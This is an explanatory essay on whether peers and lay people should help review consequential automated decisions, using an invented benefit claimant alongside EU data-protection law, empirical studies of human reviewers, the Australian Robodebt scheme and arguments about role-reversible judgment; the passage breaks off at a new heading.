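# Peers and lay people in the review of consequential automated decisions

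## Automated decisions, their review, and who can take part

Public agencies, employers, banks and online platforms use software to help decide who receives a benefit, a job interview, a loan or an account. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes by itself or largely determines by producing a score, a flag or a recommendation. Many legal systems let the affected person ask for a review, usually by an official or a professional, such as a caseworker, a doctor or a judge. Some institutions let people without such training help decide cases. Juries decide criminal trials, lay members sit beside judges in many European courts, and some online platforms have let users vote on one another's cases. The question is whether such people should also help review automated decisions, and what they would add.

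The software is often simple. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, a legal study of automated decisions in Europe, describes a housing-benefit system that uses a linear regression to calculate an amount of money from the applicant's income and the cost limits. A system for unemployment benefit checks whether the applicant meets every condition, then calculates the amount and period. Risk scoring and fraud detection, which Biber also lists among the uses in public administration, are less straightforward because they rely on predictions, which can be wrong about a person even when the calculation is correct.

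### One claimant's case

Ruth is an invented claimant. She cleans offices part-time, rents a flat with her two children and receives €620 a month in housing benefit. The population register still lists her former partner at her address, although he moved out in March. In May her brother came to stay after an operation. He stayed seven weeks and twice transferred €450 to her. Under the agency's rules a claimant must report any adult who stays longer than four weeks, and part of what that adult pays towards the household counts as income. Ruth did not report the stay. If she had, the agency would have deducted a total of €310.

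Every month the agency's software estimates the probability that each claimant's claim is too high, and it sends all cases above 0.70 to a caseworker. In July Ruth's score is 0.78. The caseworker's screen shows two reasons: a second adult at the address with undeclared earnings, and unexplained deposits. The caseworker opens the register and the bank data, finds both entries and confirms the flag. Payment stops on 1 August. Ruth gets a letter that mentions a discrepancy in her household details and gives her a month to object.

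Several people have a chance to review the system or Ruth's case. Before the system went live, whoever approved it could have questioned the use of an outdated register or the threshold of 0.70. The caseworker, the only person to see the case before the money stopped, could have telephoned Ruth. Once the letter has gone out, Ruth can ask the agency to reconsider, and a second official reads the file. If that fails, she can go to a tribunal or court. Months later, an auditor may sample stopped payments and notice how many were based on old register entries.

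Timing matters to Ruth because, if the review comes after 1 August, she will have rent to pay while she waits. In *Appeal Algorithmic Decisions*, a paper for Australia's learned academies, Matthew, Guihot and Suzor (2018) recommended that review start inside the agency and that a "normative" review, which brings in value judgments, come only after that. They advised against a single new authority for all such challenges, because software was spreading so widely that the authority would become a ministry for everything.

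### What a reviewer can check

Checking the data means checking whether the information in the file is true. In Ruth's file, the entry for her former partner is false. If her score would have been 0.55 without that entry, the software would not have sent her case to anyone.

Checking the rule means asking different questions, such as whether the statute counts a brother's grocery money as income or a programmer decided that, and whether 0.70 is a sensible place to draw the line. Outsiders can ask these questions only if they can see the rule, and agencies do not always show it. Biber describes the case of Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality that automated various social-assistance decisions. A journalist who wanted to read the source code had to go to the Administrative Court of Appeal. The municipality argued that the code was a trade secret, but the court held that it was a public document.

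Judging the individual case means deciding what should happen to Ruth based on her whole situation, including facts the database has no field for. For example, the hospital discharged her brother at a day's notice, and most of his €900 went on his own food and medicine. Changing the system means addressing the cause for all claimants, for example by refreshing the register or requiring a telephone call before any payment stops. Repairing the register in the autumn would be too late to pay Ruth's rent for August, while reversing only her decision would not help the next claimant with an old register entry.

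A formal review covers only whether officials followed the rules and procedure, given the recorded facts. Ruth's case would pass because the score was above the threshold, a caseworker looked at the entries, and the letter went out on time.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, put part of this into symbols. Let *y* be the fact that the agency wants to know: 1 if the claim is too high, 0 if it is not. Let *x* be the true values of the features that the model uses, and *x̃* the values on file. Let *p*(*x*) be the real probability that *y* = 1 for someone with features *x*, let *p̂* be the model's estimate of it, and let *τ* be the threshold. Three decisions can then come apart:

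- the decision that is correct on the true facts, *d\** = *y*;
- the decision that is correct on the features, which is 1 if *p*(*x*) > *τ* and 0 otherwise;
- the actual decision, which is 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ* and 0 otherwise.

For Ruth the actual decision is 1, because 0.78 is above 0.70. With the register corrected, and assuming that 0.55 is close to the real probability, the correct decision on the features is 0. Yet *y* = 1, because her brother's stay did make the claim too high. So the flag was right about the claim, although the evidence the agency should have had did not support it. A reviewer who corrects the register but doesn't phone Ruth will restore the payment without hearing about her brother's stay.

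Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should make a decision-maker, by its own standards, reverse a decision. The first is false feature values, such as the register entry. The second is evidence that the model leaves out and that would overturn the result. The third is disagreement about the same person between models with equally good support. If the agency could have trained ten equally good models, and four of them would have put Ruth below 0.70, her rent depended on which model the agency happened to choose.

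The usual explanations of a model's output do not provide this kind of evidence. Suppose the letter had said that Ruth would have scored below the threshold without the two deposits. She would then know how to avoid a flag next time, but not whether this flag was a mistake, which is what she needs to know for an appeal.

### Who can take part

In expert review, someone chosen for their professional knowledge re-examines a decision. The official, the judge and the auditor in Ruth's story all do this. A lay reviewer has no professional training in the matter decided. A peer is someone in the same position as the affected person, so Ruth's peers are other benefit claimants and a driver's peers are other drivers. A person can be a lay reviewer without being a peer, or a peer without being a lay reviewer, though people often confuse the two. For example, a retired banker on a jury would be a lay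 reviewer in Ruth's case but not her peer. A claimant who once worked as a benefits adviser would be her peer, but their professional background means they would hardly count as a lay reviewer.

Lay people and peers take part in review in several substantively different ways. The table gives the typical form of each, but actual review bodies vary.

| Form | Who sits | How members get their seats | What they see | Whether the verdict binds |
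|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer panel | A small group of peers, who hear an individual appeal and vote | The organisation, or an association of peers, picks them from volunteers | The case file, and often the affected person too | The organisation's rules settle this; the vote may be final or only advice |
| Jury | Usually between six and fifteen lay people | By lot from a list of residents or voters, after which the court excludes some | The evidence that the parties present at trial, with a judge's directions on the law | Yes, on the questions that the court puts to it |
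| Mixed court | Professional judges and lay members, who decide together | Lay members by nomination, election or appointment, often for a term of years | The same hearing as the judge; access to the written file varies | Yes, subject to appeal |
| Online user vote | Anything from a handful of users to thousands, each voting alone | Users volunteer, and the platform sets entry conditions such as the age of the account | A short standard extract, such as a reported message or each side's statement | The platform settles this; the count may trigger the result automatically |
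| Citizens' jury | A dozen or more ordinary people, who deliberate for some days | By lot, with quotas so that the group resembles the population | Briefings and witnesses on a policy, and no individual files | No, it recommends |

A peer panel, a jury or a mixed court could each hear Ruth's appeal. An online vote could in principle decide it too, but it would show her bank records to strangers, which is enough reason not to use one in most welfare cases. A citizens' jury would not consider Ruth's case, but it could say where the threshold should be set, or whether the agency may stop a payment before anyone has spoken to the claimant.

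The form also does not specify at what stage the group reviews decisions. If five claimants review flags before payments stop, they can prevent harm, but they have to keep pace with the system and look at either every flag or a sample. If they hear appeals instead, they see far fewer cases, and only those of claimants who objected. Ruth has a month to object, and many people in her position will miss the deadline.

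### Accuracy, legitimacy and concrete justice

Accuracy is how often decisions match the facts or the later outcome. Review can raise or lower it, because reviewers also make mistakes. A false overturn is a correct decision that review reverses. Suppose an agency stops 1,000 payments, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly, and reviewers check them all. If they reverse 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and 10 per cent of the right ones, they correct 60 errors but make 90 new ones, and accuracy falls from 90 to 87 per cent. The agency might still want the review if wrongly stopping a payment does more damage than wrongly continuing one.

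Legitimacy is the right to decide. Philosophers and lawyers usually mean normative legitimacy, which a body has if it holds that right. Psychologists and pollsters measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that the body holds it. A body can have either without the other.

Concrete justice is a result that is fair given the particulars of one case, including those the rule leaves out. In 2018, Matthew and colleagues feared that automation would leave less room for it. They argued that once software has standardised a decision, the staff who carry it out may find it hard to depart from the standard result, even where the legislature meant to let them allow for extenuating circumstances. They also held that AI was unlikely to be capable of value judgments. That claim has held up poorly, but their concern about staff does not depend on it.

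Accuracy, concrete justice and perceived legitimacy can conflict in Ruth's case. Suppose that five other claimants hear her appeal, restore the full payment and waive the €310. Their decision is a false overturn, and so inaccurate, because the claim was too high. It is easy to defend as concrete justice, given why her brother came and where his money went. People may disagree about whether it is legitimate. Ruth may well accept a verdict from people who know what it is like to live on the benefit, but a neighbour who reported her own lodger on time, and lost the money, may think that the panel had no right to forgive anyone.

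Now suppose that a judge, working from the file alone, restores the payment but deducts the €310. The judge has the facts right, but Ruth may still reject the ruling because nobody let her explain. Evidence on one of these values therefore cannot replace evidence on another. If claimants say in a survey that they trust peer panels, we still don't know whether the panels get the facts right.

### What the law requires

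The central provision in the European Union is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

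An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, as it usually will for a benefits agency, the statute must include "suitable measures" to protect people, but the article does not list them. Ruth's claim to a human reviewer therefore depends partly on national law.

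It also depends on the word "solely". A caseworker confirmed Ruth's flag, so the agency could argue that a human decided. The Court of Justice of the EU made that argument harder in *SCHUFA*, which Biber identifies as the first Article 22 case to reach the court. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, whom the lender then turned down. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

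In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency that produced it would not have to. Ruth's case differs because her agency both produces the score and makes the decision. The reasoning still seems to apply to her if caseworkers routinely confirm flags.

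Article 22 still stands as adopted in 2016, but a change is under negotiation. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law, on 19 November 2025. The Commission's text replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with conditions under which organisations may take them. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this gave up a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the decision.

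The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, resisted the first of these changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, restores the "right not to be subject". Barczentewicz, who wanted bolder reform, interprets this in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) as preserving the reading that the Court endorsed in *SCHUFA*. In the Council's draft, the point about contracts now appears only in a recital, an explanatory passage that lacks the binding force of an article.

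The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and talks are now on hold until Parliament settles its own. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Parliament expected to do so in February. That date looks doubtful, because *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a notice from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's negotiations are paused after a quarrel inside its largest group.

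All these versions require a human but hardly specify who. The May draft keeps the existing phrase, "human intervention on the part of the controller", so the human must be provided by the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The phrase leaves open whether that human is a senior caseworker, a temporary call-centre worker or a panel of claimants convened by the agency. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 add that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This excludes a reviewer who merely approves decisions but does not, on its face, exclude a peer panel with real powers.

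Newer laws favour professionals slightly more. The EU's AI Act treats many systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk and requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Barczentewicz notes that negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. The Platform Work Directive has its own rules on human review for drivers and couriers.

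Competence, though, could mean understanding statistics, benefit law, or what happens to a household budget when a sick relative moves in. According to Barczentewicz, the May draft would have the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy regulators, write guidelines on the criteria for decisions under Article 22. If that clause is kept, the Board could say more about who the human reviewer should be.

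## How review by officials and experts falls short

A reviewer can have the authority and competence described in the European guidelines and still leave Ruth's payment stopped. The caseworker who confirmed her flag was not careless by the agency's standards. Such a review can go wrong because of the reviewer, because of what Ruth can find out and prove, or because of what the agency does after it loses a case. Most of the studies below are of courts and universities where people made the decisions, sometimes with a score in front of them.

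### Checking the file against the rule

Formal review suits a busy agency because the reviewer needs only the file and the rule. But with only those, the reviewer cannot tell a false entry from a true one. Ruth's caseworker checked the flag against the population register, but the flag came from that register, so the two were bound to agree.

Reviewers under pressure may not manage even the formal check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A court grants a default judgment when the defendant in a civil case never responds. The plaintiffs were debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue the debtors. No software decided the cases. The court's staff receive as many as 30,000 debt-collection requests a year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each and have to verify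 more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

The team trained law students to re-examine 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three students annotated each case, taking about 14 minutes per case. In 4 per cent they found a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue on. In 10 per cent the court should have reduced the sum, and in 32 per cent the plaintiff should have amended the papers first. Of 92 requests the team sampled at random, six had a defect of the most serious kind, and the court had granted all 92. A reviewer could have found all of these errors in the papers.

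More time would not help a person whose best argument is a fact that the rule ignores. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, a 2020 law review article, Huq compares a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with an instruction to drive reasonably. A driver accused of driving unreasonably can argue that the road was empty, but an empty road is no defence to breaking the speed limit. Huq thinks that benefit rules often resemble the speed limit, and that officials develop sub-rules even for open standards once they have applied them to thousands of cases. If so, a human who applies the agency's rule to Ruth will deduct the €310 just as software would.

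Huq concludes that human review will rarely add anything in such cases, but that follows only if the reviewer has no power to depart from the rule. As Matthew and colleagues pointed out, legislatures sometimes want staff to allow for extenuating circumstances. In those cases, a reviewer who looks only at the listed facts fails to apply part of the law.

### Deferring to the score

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. It could arise in Ruth's agency because a caseworker can agree with the flag in one click, but one who disagrees may have to ring the claimant, write a justification, and take the blame if the claim does turn out to be too high. The caseworker also sees the score first, and so sees two "unexplained" deposits before wondering whether anyone has asked for an explanation.

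In 2020 Huq found no strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies with mixed results. Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues, however, found that staff on a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

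Overriding an algorithm can reduce racial disparities or add to them. Cheng and colleagues found that call screeners on the same hotline, in Allegheny County, narrowed the gap between the rates at which they took up Black and white children's cases. The gap was 9 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent that would have resulted from following the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode a recommended bail default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

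Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions round. Software scored each of 19,545 applications from 1 to 10 according to the predicted probability of admission. Admissions officers saw the score beside the application and made the decision themselves, without any cut-off. The researchers had trained two models of similar accuracy, one on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two years, and a random draw determined which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73 per cent), so chance determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower of two equally defensible scores for these people.

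Which score the officers saw made little difference to their decisions. They admitted about 4.4 per cent of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one. The gap of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it did not consistently grow when the two scores were further apart.

This result is encouraging for expert review, because the officers evidently did not just follow the score. But the experiment cannot rule out a modest effect. The standard error was 0.33 points, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as one point, which would mean a quarter more admissions among people with a 4 per cent admission rate. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, whereas Ruth's caseworker had a flag and two reasons. Lee and colleagues measured only whether the score changed the decision. They deliberately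 did not assess whether the officers admitted the right people, since admissions have no agreed right answer.

Default judgments more or less have right answers, so Worledge and colleagues could test deference directly. They built an assistant based on a large language model. It marks each legal requirement as satisfied or not and cites the supporting passage in the court papers. They then recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes, and had each review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students worked with the assistant.

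Students without the assistant judged the average requirement correctly about 88 per cent of the time. Those with it reached about 94 per cent and took a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. So there was some automation bias, but it reduced accuracy by less than the assistant improved it. The citations may have helped, because checking a quoted date against the page is quicker than searching 55 pages for it.

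The unaided students did better than the court's record would suggest. They rejected 73 per cent of the cases with a defect that barred judgment, though there were only 11 such cases. They had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff get, which suggests that part of the court's problem is workload rather than the limits of professional judgment. But they also wrongly rejected 18 per cent of the cases without such a defect. Experienced court staff might do better than either group, or rely more heavily on the assistant.

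### Reviewers who disagree with one another

The official who reconsiders Ruth's case may be stricter than a colleague would be. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a hearing, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond or set a cash sum that the defendant had to pay or cover with a bond before release. The magistrates made these decisions themselves, and the researchers used software only afterwards, to test whether simple rules could reproduce them.

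For each magistrate, the researchers computed a set of small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, here about such things as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. They set aside every case that none of the magistrate's good trees predicted correctly, about 18 per cent of the total, and fitted a tree at most five questions deep to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, this tree reproduced at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions.

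That figure overstates how well the simple rules work, since the researchers had already removed the cases that simple rules get wrong. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so a rule that always refused would match most of their decisions. Balanced accuracy, a fairer measure that gives grants and refusals equal weight, was 93 per cent for one magistrate and 75 per cent for another, so some magistrates still seem to follow something close to a formula.

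The researchers read 100 of the cases they had set aside and found an explanation in every one. Some had errors on the form, some depended on charges outside the county, and in others the magistrate had learned something that was not in the database. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted him a personal bond. Manchanda and colleagues treat such cases as noise, which is reasonable if the aim is to model a magistrate's habits, but for concrete justice they are a good reason to hold a hearing. No field recorded where that defendant had been or, in Ruth's case, the operation that brought her brother to her flat.

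The magistrates did much worse on consistency. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time, close to a coin toss. Their decision trees imply that two of the magistrates would disagree on 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or under. Unrecorded facts may explain some of the disagreement between magistrates. But such facts also vary among one magistrate's own cases, where agreement was much higher, so much of the difference probably comes from the magistrates.

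### What a challenger has to show

Even a careful and consistent reviewer needs evidence. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two standards for a challenger's evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the decision-maker ought to look again. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Ruth could bring her former partner's new tenancy agreement, which proves that the register is wrong and should trigger a review. To have the flag withdrawn, she may also need to show that her score would have been below 0.70 without the false entry, but only the agency can run the software.

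Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactual explanations would close this gap. These are statements of what would have changed the result, such as the one about Ruth's two deposits. They are easy to produce and understand, but they work poorly for someone challenging a decision.

Many statements about what would have changed a decision can be true at once. Suppose a company's software rejects a job applicant called Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. The second statement is a ground for challenging the decision, but the company has an incentive to send him the first. Characteristics can also matter only in combination. A woman of colour might still have been rejected if she were a white woman or a man of colour, but accepted if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination,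 and with ten suspect characteristics there are 1,023 of them.

The challenger may also need specialist knowledge. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, software predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. He can argue this only if he knows why the software counts veganism as a risk and how his own condition differs. Huang and Grote think explanations are the wrong tool for plain data errors, and that the organisation should simply show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

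Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result. Suppose an explanation implies that Ruth's score would have been lower if her brother had given her more money. That looks absurd, and she might think she has found an error in the software. They show that even if her intuition is right, the conflict establishes only that the model goes wrong somewhere among cases close to hers. Most models go wrong somewhere, so the agency can concede the point and keep the decision.

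They propose that organisations tell people how much equally good models disagree about them. As noted earlier, four models out of ten might have put Ruth below 0.70. If her true features warrant a flag, those four are wrong about her, and if they do not, the other six are. So a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, provided that the data about her are correct. More generally, the probability of error is at least the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, where *q* is the share of models that flag her. A 40 per cent risk surely meets the triggering standard. It is less clear whether it meets the overturn standard, because most of the models would still flag her.

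As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions, with a caseworker to help choose them. Unrestricted questions could expose other people's data or let someone reconstruct the model. The caseworker would bring legal and statistical knowledge and a memory of earlier challenges. Huang and Grote accept that this costs money, whereas simple explanations were attractive because they were cheap. An experienced fellow claimant might also remember some earlier challenges, but would probably lack the statistical knowledge.

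### Who appeals

All this assumes that the affected person objects. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt-collection cases, according to figures that Worledge and colleagues cite. In the other cases, nobody is there to tell the court that the debt is too old or the sum is wrong, so the four-minute check has to catch those errors.

The people who appeal may not be the ones with good grounds to do so. Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq then imagines an Elizabeth Taylor who was correctly refused but appeals anyway. He expects money, education and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and he doubts that a reviewer can reliably tell wrongful refusals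 from correct ones.

Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* applies the same reasoning to school examinations. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final papers and used data analysis to help estimate the grades of 175,000 students. If wealthier families are better at challenging low grades, a right to individual appeals could widen the gap between rich and poor students, even if every appeal gets a fair hearing. Neither Huq nor the essay gives figures on who appealed and who won, so this is a prediction, though a plausible one. It would apply to a peer panel as much as to a judge if the panel waited for people to come forward.

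### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

More broadly, Huq challenges the idea behind Article 22, that people have a right to a human decision. He argues that because people design, train and adjust every model, the right makes sense only as a demand for someone to step in after the software has dealt with the case. He considers four possible justifications for it.

The first is accuracy, which American courts treat as a quality of a whole system, without promising everyone a correct result. Huq thinks software usually makes fewer mistakes than people on tasks that both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence defendants by Berk and colleagues, which estimated that relying on a model's forecasts could cut reoffending among those released from 20 to 10 per cent.

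The affected person may also want to take part in the decision and to give reasons. Huq is not convinced that meeting an official is good for anyone's dignity. The official is a hurried stranger who goes through the person's failings and may come to dislike them, and some claimants might prefer a machine that does not judge them. Huq takes the interest in giving reasons more seriously, because someone like Catherine Taylor may be the only person who knows that the record is wrong. But he replies that a right to review would also bring in people like Elizabeth, and that reviewers would make new mistakes.

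A third justification is that the state may owe people reasons, or treatment as individuals. Huq answers that governments do many things without giving reasons, that the designers of software had reasons when they built it, and that human judgment relies on generalisations too. He concedes one objection, to using statistical evidence to blame people for past acts. The evidence would look the same whether or not a particular person had committed the act, so punishing people on that basis gives nobody a reason to behave well. This objection would apply if Ruth's agency fined her for fraud based on a score of 0.78.

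Finally, Huq considers whether human review might have benefits beyond the single case, such as slowing down an overactive state, guarding against automation bias, or keeping the law open to change. He accepts that these benefits could be real, but sees no reason to make them depend on whether scattered individuals happen to appeal.

Much of this criticism rests on the claim that human review tends to add errors. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking more facts into account leads on average to no more mistakes, and often fewer, but their proof assumes a decision-maker who weighs every fact perfectly. Huq cites studies in which probation officers overrode the scores of risk-assessment tools and made the predictions less accurate. His other main example is federal sentencing, where differences between judges rose sharply after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory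 in 2005, nearly doubling in some districts. Some studies found that racial gaps widened as well.

The probation studies are good evidence against letting an official second-guess a forecast. They are weaker evidence against a reviewer who finds that the register is five months out of date, because that reviewer is correcting an input rather than trying to predict better than the model. The sentencing figures measure disagreement, and a wider spread of sentences does not by itself show that more of them were wrong.

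One example in the Psyche essay is also evidence against its argument. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system for unemployment claims flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent by algorithm, and about 85 per cent of those flags were false. Where staff worked with the system, about 44 per cent were false. The essay calls this not much better than flipping a coin, which is fair, but it is about half the error rate of the software alone. Staff may have handled easier cases, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to them.

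Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. Regulators would test the software and its training data, and any flaw they found would be fixed for everyone. He limited the argument to predictions because in 2020 he thought software could not handle causal and moral questions. Software can now handle more, which if anything gives his argument a wider reach. But his proposal only works if someone wants to find the flaws and then acts on them.

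### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, expert reviewers found the flaw, but the agency continued the scheme. It began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded the following year. The Department of Human Services compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with their tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures often covered a whole year. When a recipient did not explain a discrepancy with payslips or bank statements, the department's software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as income in every fortnight.

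Suppose a man earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses his job, and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads his earnings over the whole year, at A$500 a fortnight. The software counts the A$500 in each of the thirteen fortnights on benefits as undeclared income and calculates a debt he does not owe. To clear himself, he has to produce payslips, which may be years old and from an employer that no longer exists.

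People could ask the department to reconsider and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which decided cases afresh. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that the department had to prove a debt and could not do so by averaging alone. He and other members set aside further debts on the same ground. Expert review worked as it should here, because Carney asked whether the procedure had any basis in law as well as whether officials had followed it.

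The rulings did not stop the scheme. Most recipients never reached the tribunal, and a decision at its first level settled only the case in hand. The tribunal heard these appeals in private and did not routinely publish the results, so other recipients could not find or rely on them. The department could have appealed to the second level, which did publish its decisions, but it let the rulings stand, adjusted the debts concerned and went on averaging everyone else's income.

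Something similar happened when Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019. The department reduced her debt to nothing, which left the court with little to decide. The government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful only after Deanna Amato brought a second case, in which it made the concession in November 2019. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$720 million.

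The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, and it criticised the department for neither contesting the tribunal's rulings nor acting on them. Among other things, it recommended that agencies alert senior officials to significant tribunal decisions and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions.

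Robodebt supports Huq's view that correcting individual decisions can leave a bad system in place, but it gives less support to his remedy. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reviewed the whole scheme in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better support, but did not declare averaging unlawful. Tribunal members, hearing one appeal at a time, had already seen the problem. A panel of fellow recipients in Carney's place might have seen it too, but the department could have ignored their rulings just as easily.

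## Moral and political arguments for and against judgment by peers

Robodebt continued after tribunal members had found the mistake in it, so finding more mistakes cannot be the whole case for adding reviewers. Some philosophers and lawyers want ordinary people to judge because they think it matters who decides, even when the result would be the same. Most of them write about criminal courts, so their arguments need adapting before they apply to an automated decision to stop a housing payment.

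### Role-reversibility

People usually defend human judgment by pointing out that humans notice errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect that defence to weaken as machines improve, and they look for one that would survive. They argue that in a democracy those who judge should be open to judgment themselves, a condition they call role-reversibility. In numbered form, the argument runs roughly like this:

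1. In a democracy, citizens share responsibility for the judgments that public institutions make about any of them.
2. They can share it only if the roles are reversible. The person judging could have been the one judged, and the person judged could have been the one judging.
3. Nobody can put a machine on trial in any meaningful way, because it has no liberty, home or income to lose.
4. So a judgment by a machine is not an act of self-government, even when it is correct.
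5. A democracy therefore has a reason to leave some judgments to people, even if machines would make them more accurately.

Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, quotes what the judge and the person judged should be able to tell each other. The judge should be able to say that "we" imposed these constraints "on ourselves", and that someone else just happens to have to answer to them this time. The person judged should be able to say that someone else just happens to be doing the judging.

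The criminal jury is Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example because jurors come from the public to whom the criminal law applies, and go back to it when the trial ends. A juror who convicts a motorist of dangerous driving probably drives too, and is subject to the same law. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that jurors respond as human beings rather than as officials, which keeps the human cost of a verdict in view even if a judge would have reached the same one. Their argument doesn't depend on jurors having a better sense of right and wrong than judges. They concede that their rationale was not really why juries came into existence. They also accept the odd implication that courts will be ready for robot jurors once they have robot defendants.

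The argument rules out software but not Ruth's caseworker, who is also a citizen and could lose a job and need housing benefit next year. Requiring a peer, and not just a human, takes another premise, for example that judgment is better the more likely the judge is to end up in the other person's place. Pasquale moves in this direction in a Jotwell review, where he extends the argument from courts to public agencies and holds that they owe people a hearing before someone who can grasp "the brutal need resulting from the loss of benefits". Another claimant may well grasp that need better than a salaried official does. But this is a claim about what people understand, which evidence could refute, whereas role-reversibility was meant to hold whatever the evidence showed.

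Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, agrees that role-reversibility is necessary as long as humans judge, but objects that it is only a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, role-reversibility may matter because people who are exempt from a rule tend to apply it carelessly or in their own favour. An official who will never be poor may need reminding what it means to live on €620 a month. Software has no comfortable salary and gains nothing by refusing Ruth, so this danger may not arise. If software is careless in some other way, testing it may work better than requiring a judge who could face the same decision.

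This objection fails if role-reversibility is valuable in itself, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson believe. Until 2005 the last court of appeal for Barbados was the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which sits in London. Someone could think that its judges, who would never live under their own decisions, handled Barbadian cases well and still think that Barbadians should handle them. So role-reversibility does seem to have value beyond good results.

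But it looks more like the value of a community running its own courts, and a community could do that with software it could inspect and get rid of. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests what this would take. People recognise an authority if its decisions appear reasoned, have an identifiable author, and are ones that author has to answer for. Without these things, automated decisions amount to "governance by no one". Ruth's agency could in principle meet all three conditions even if no one could ever put its software on trial.

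Step 4 is therefore too strong. Citizens who vote for a system and can repeal it are governing themselves to some degree, though they participate less than jurors do. Step 5 holds only in a weaker form, as one reason to weigh against others. If software halved the number of people whose payments were wrongly stopped, that reason would have to be very strong to justify keeping the old arrangement.

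### Whether mercy can be automated

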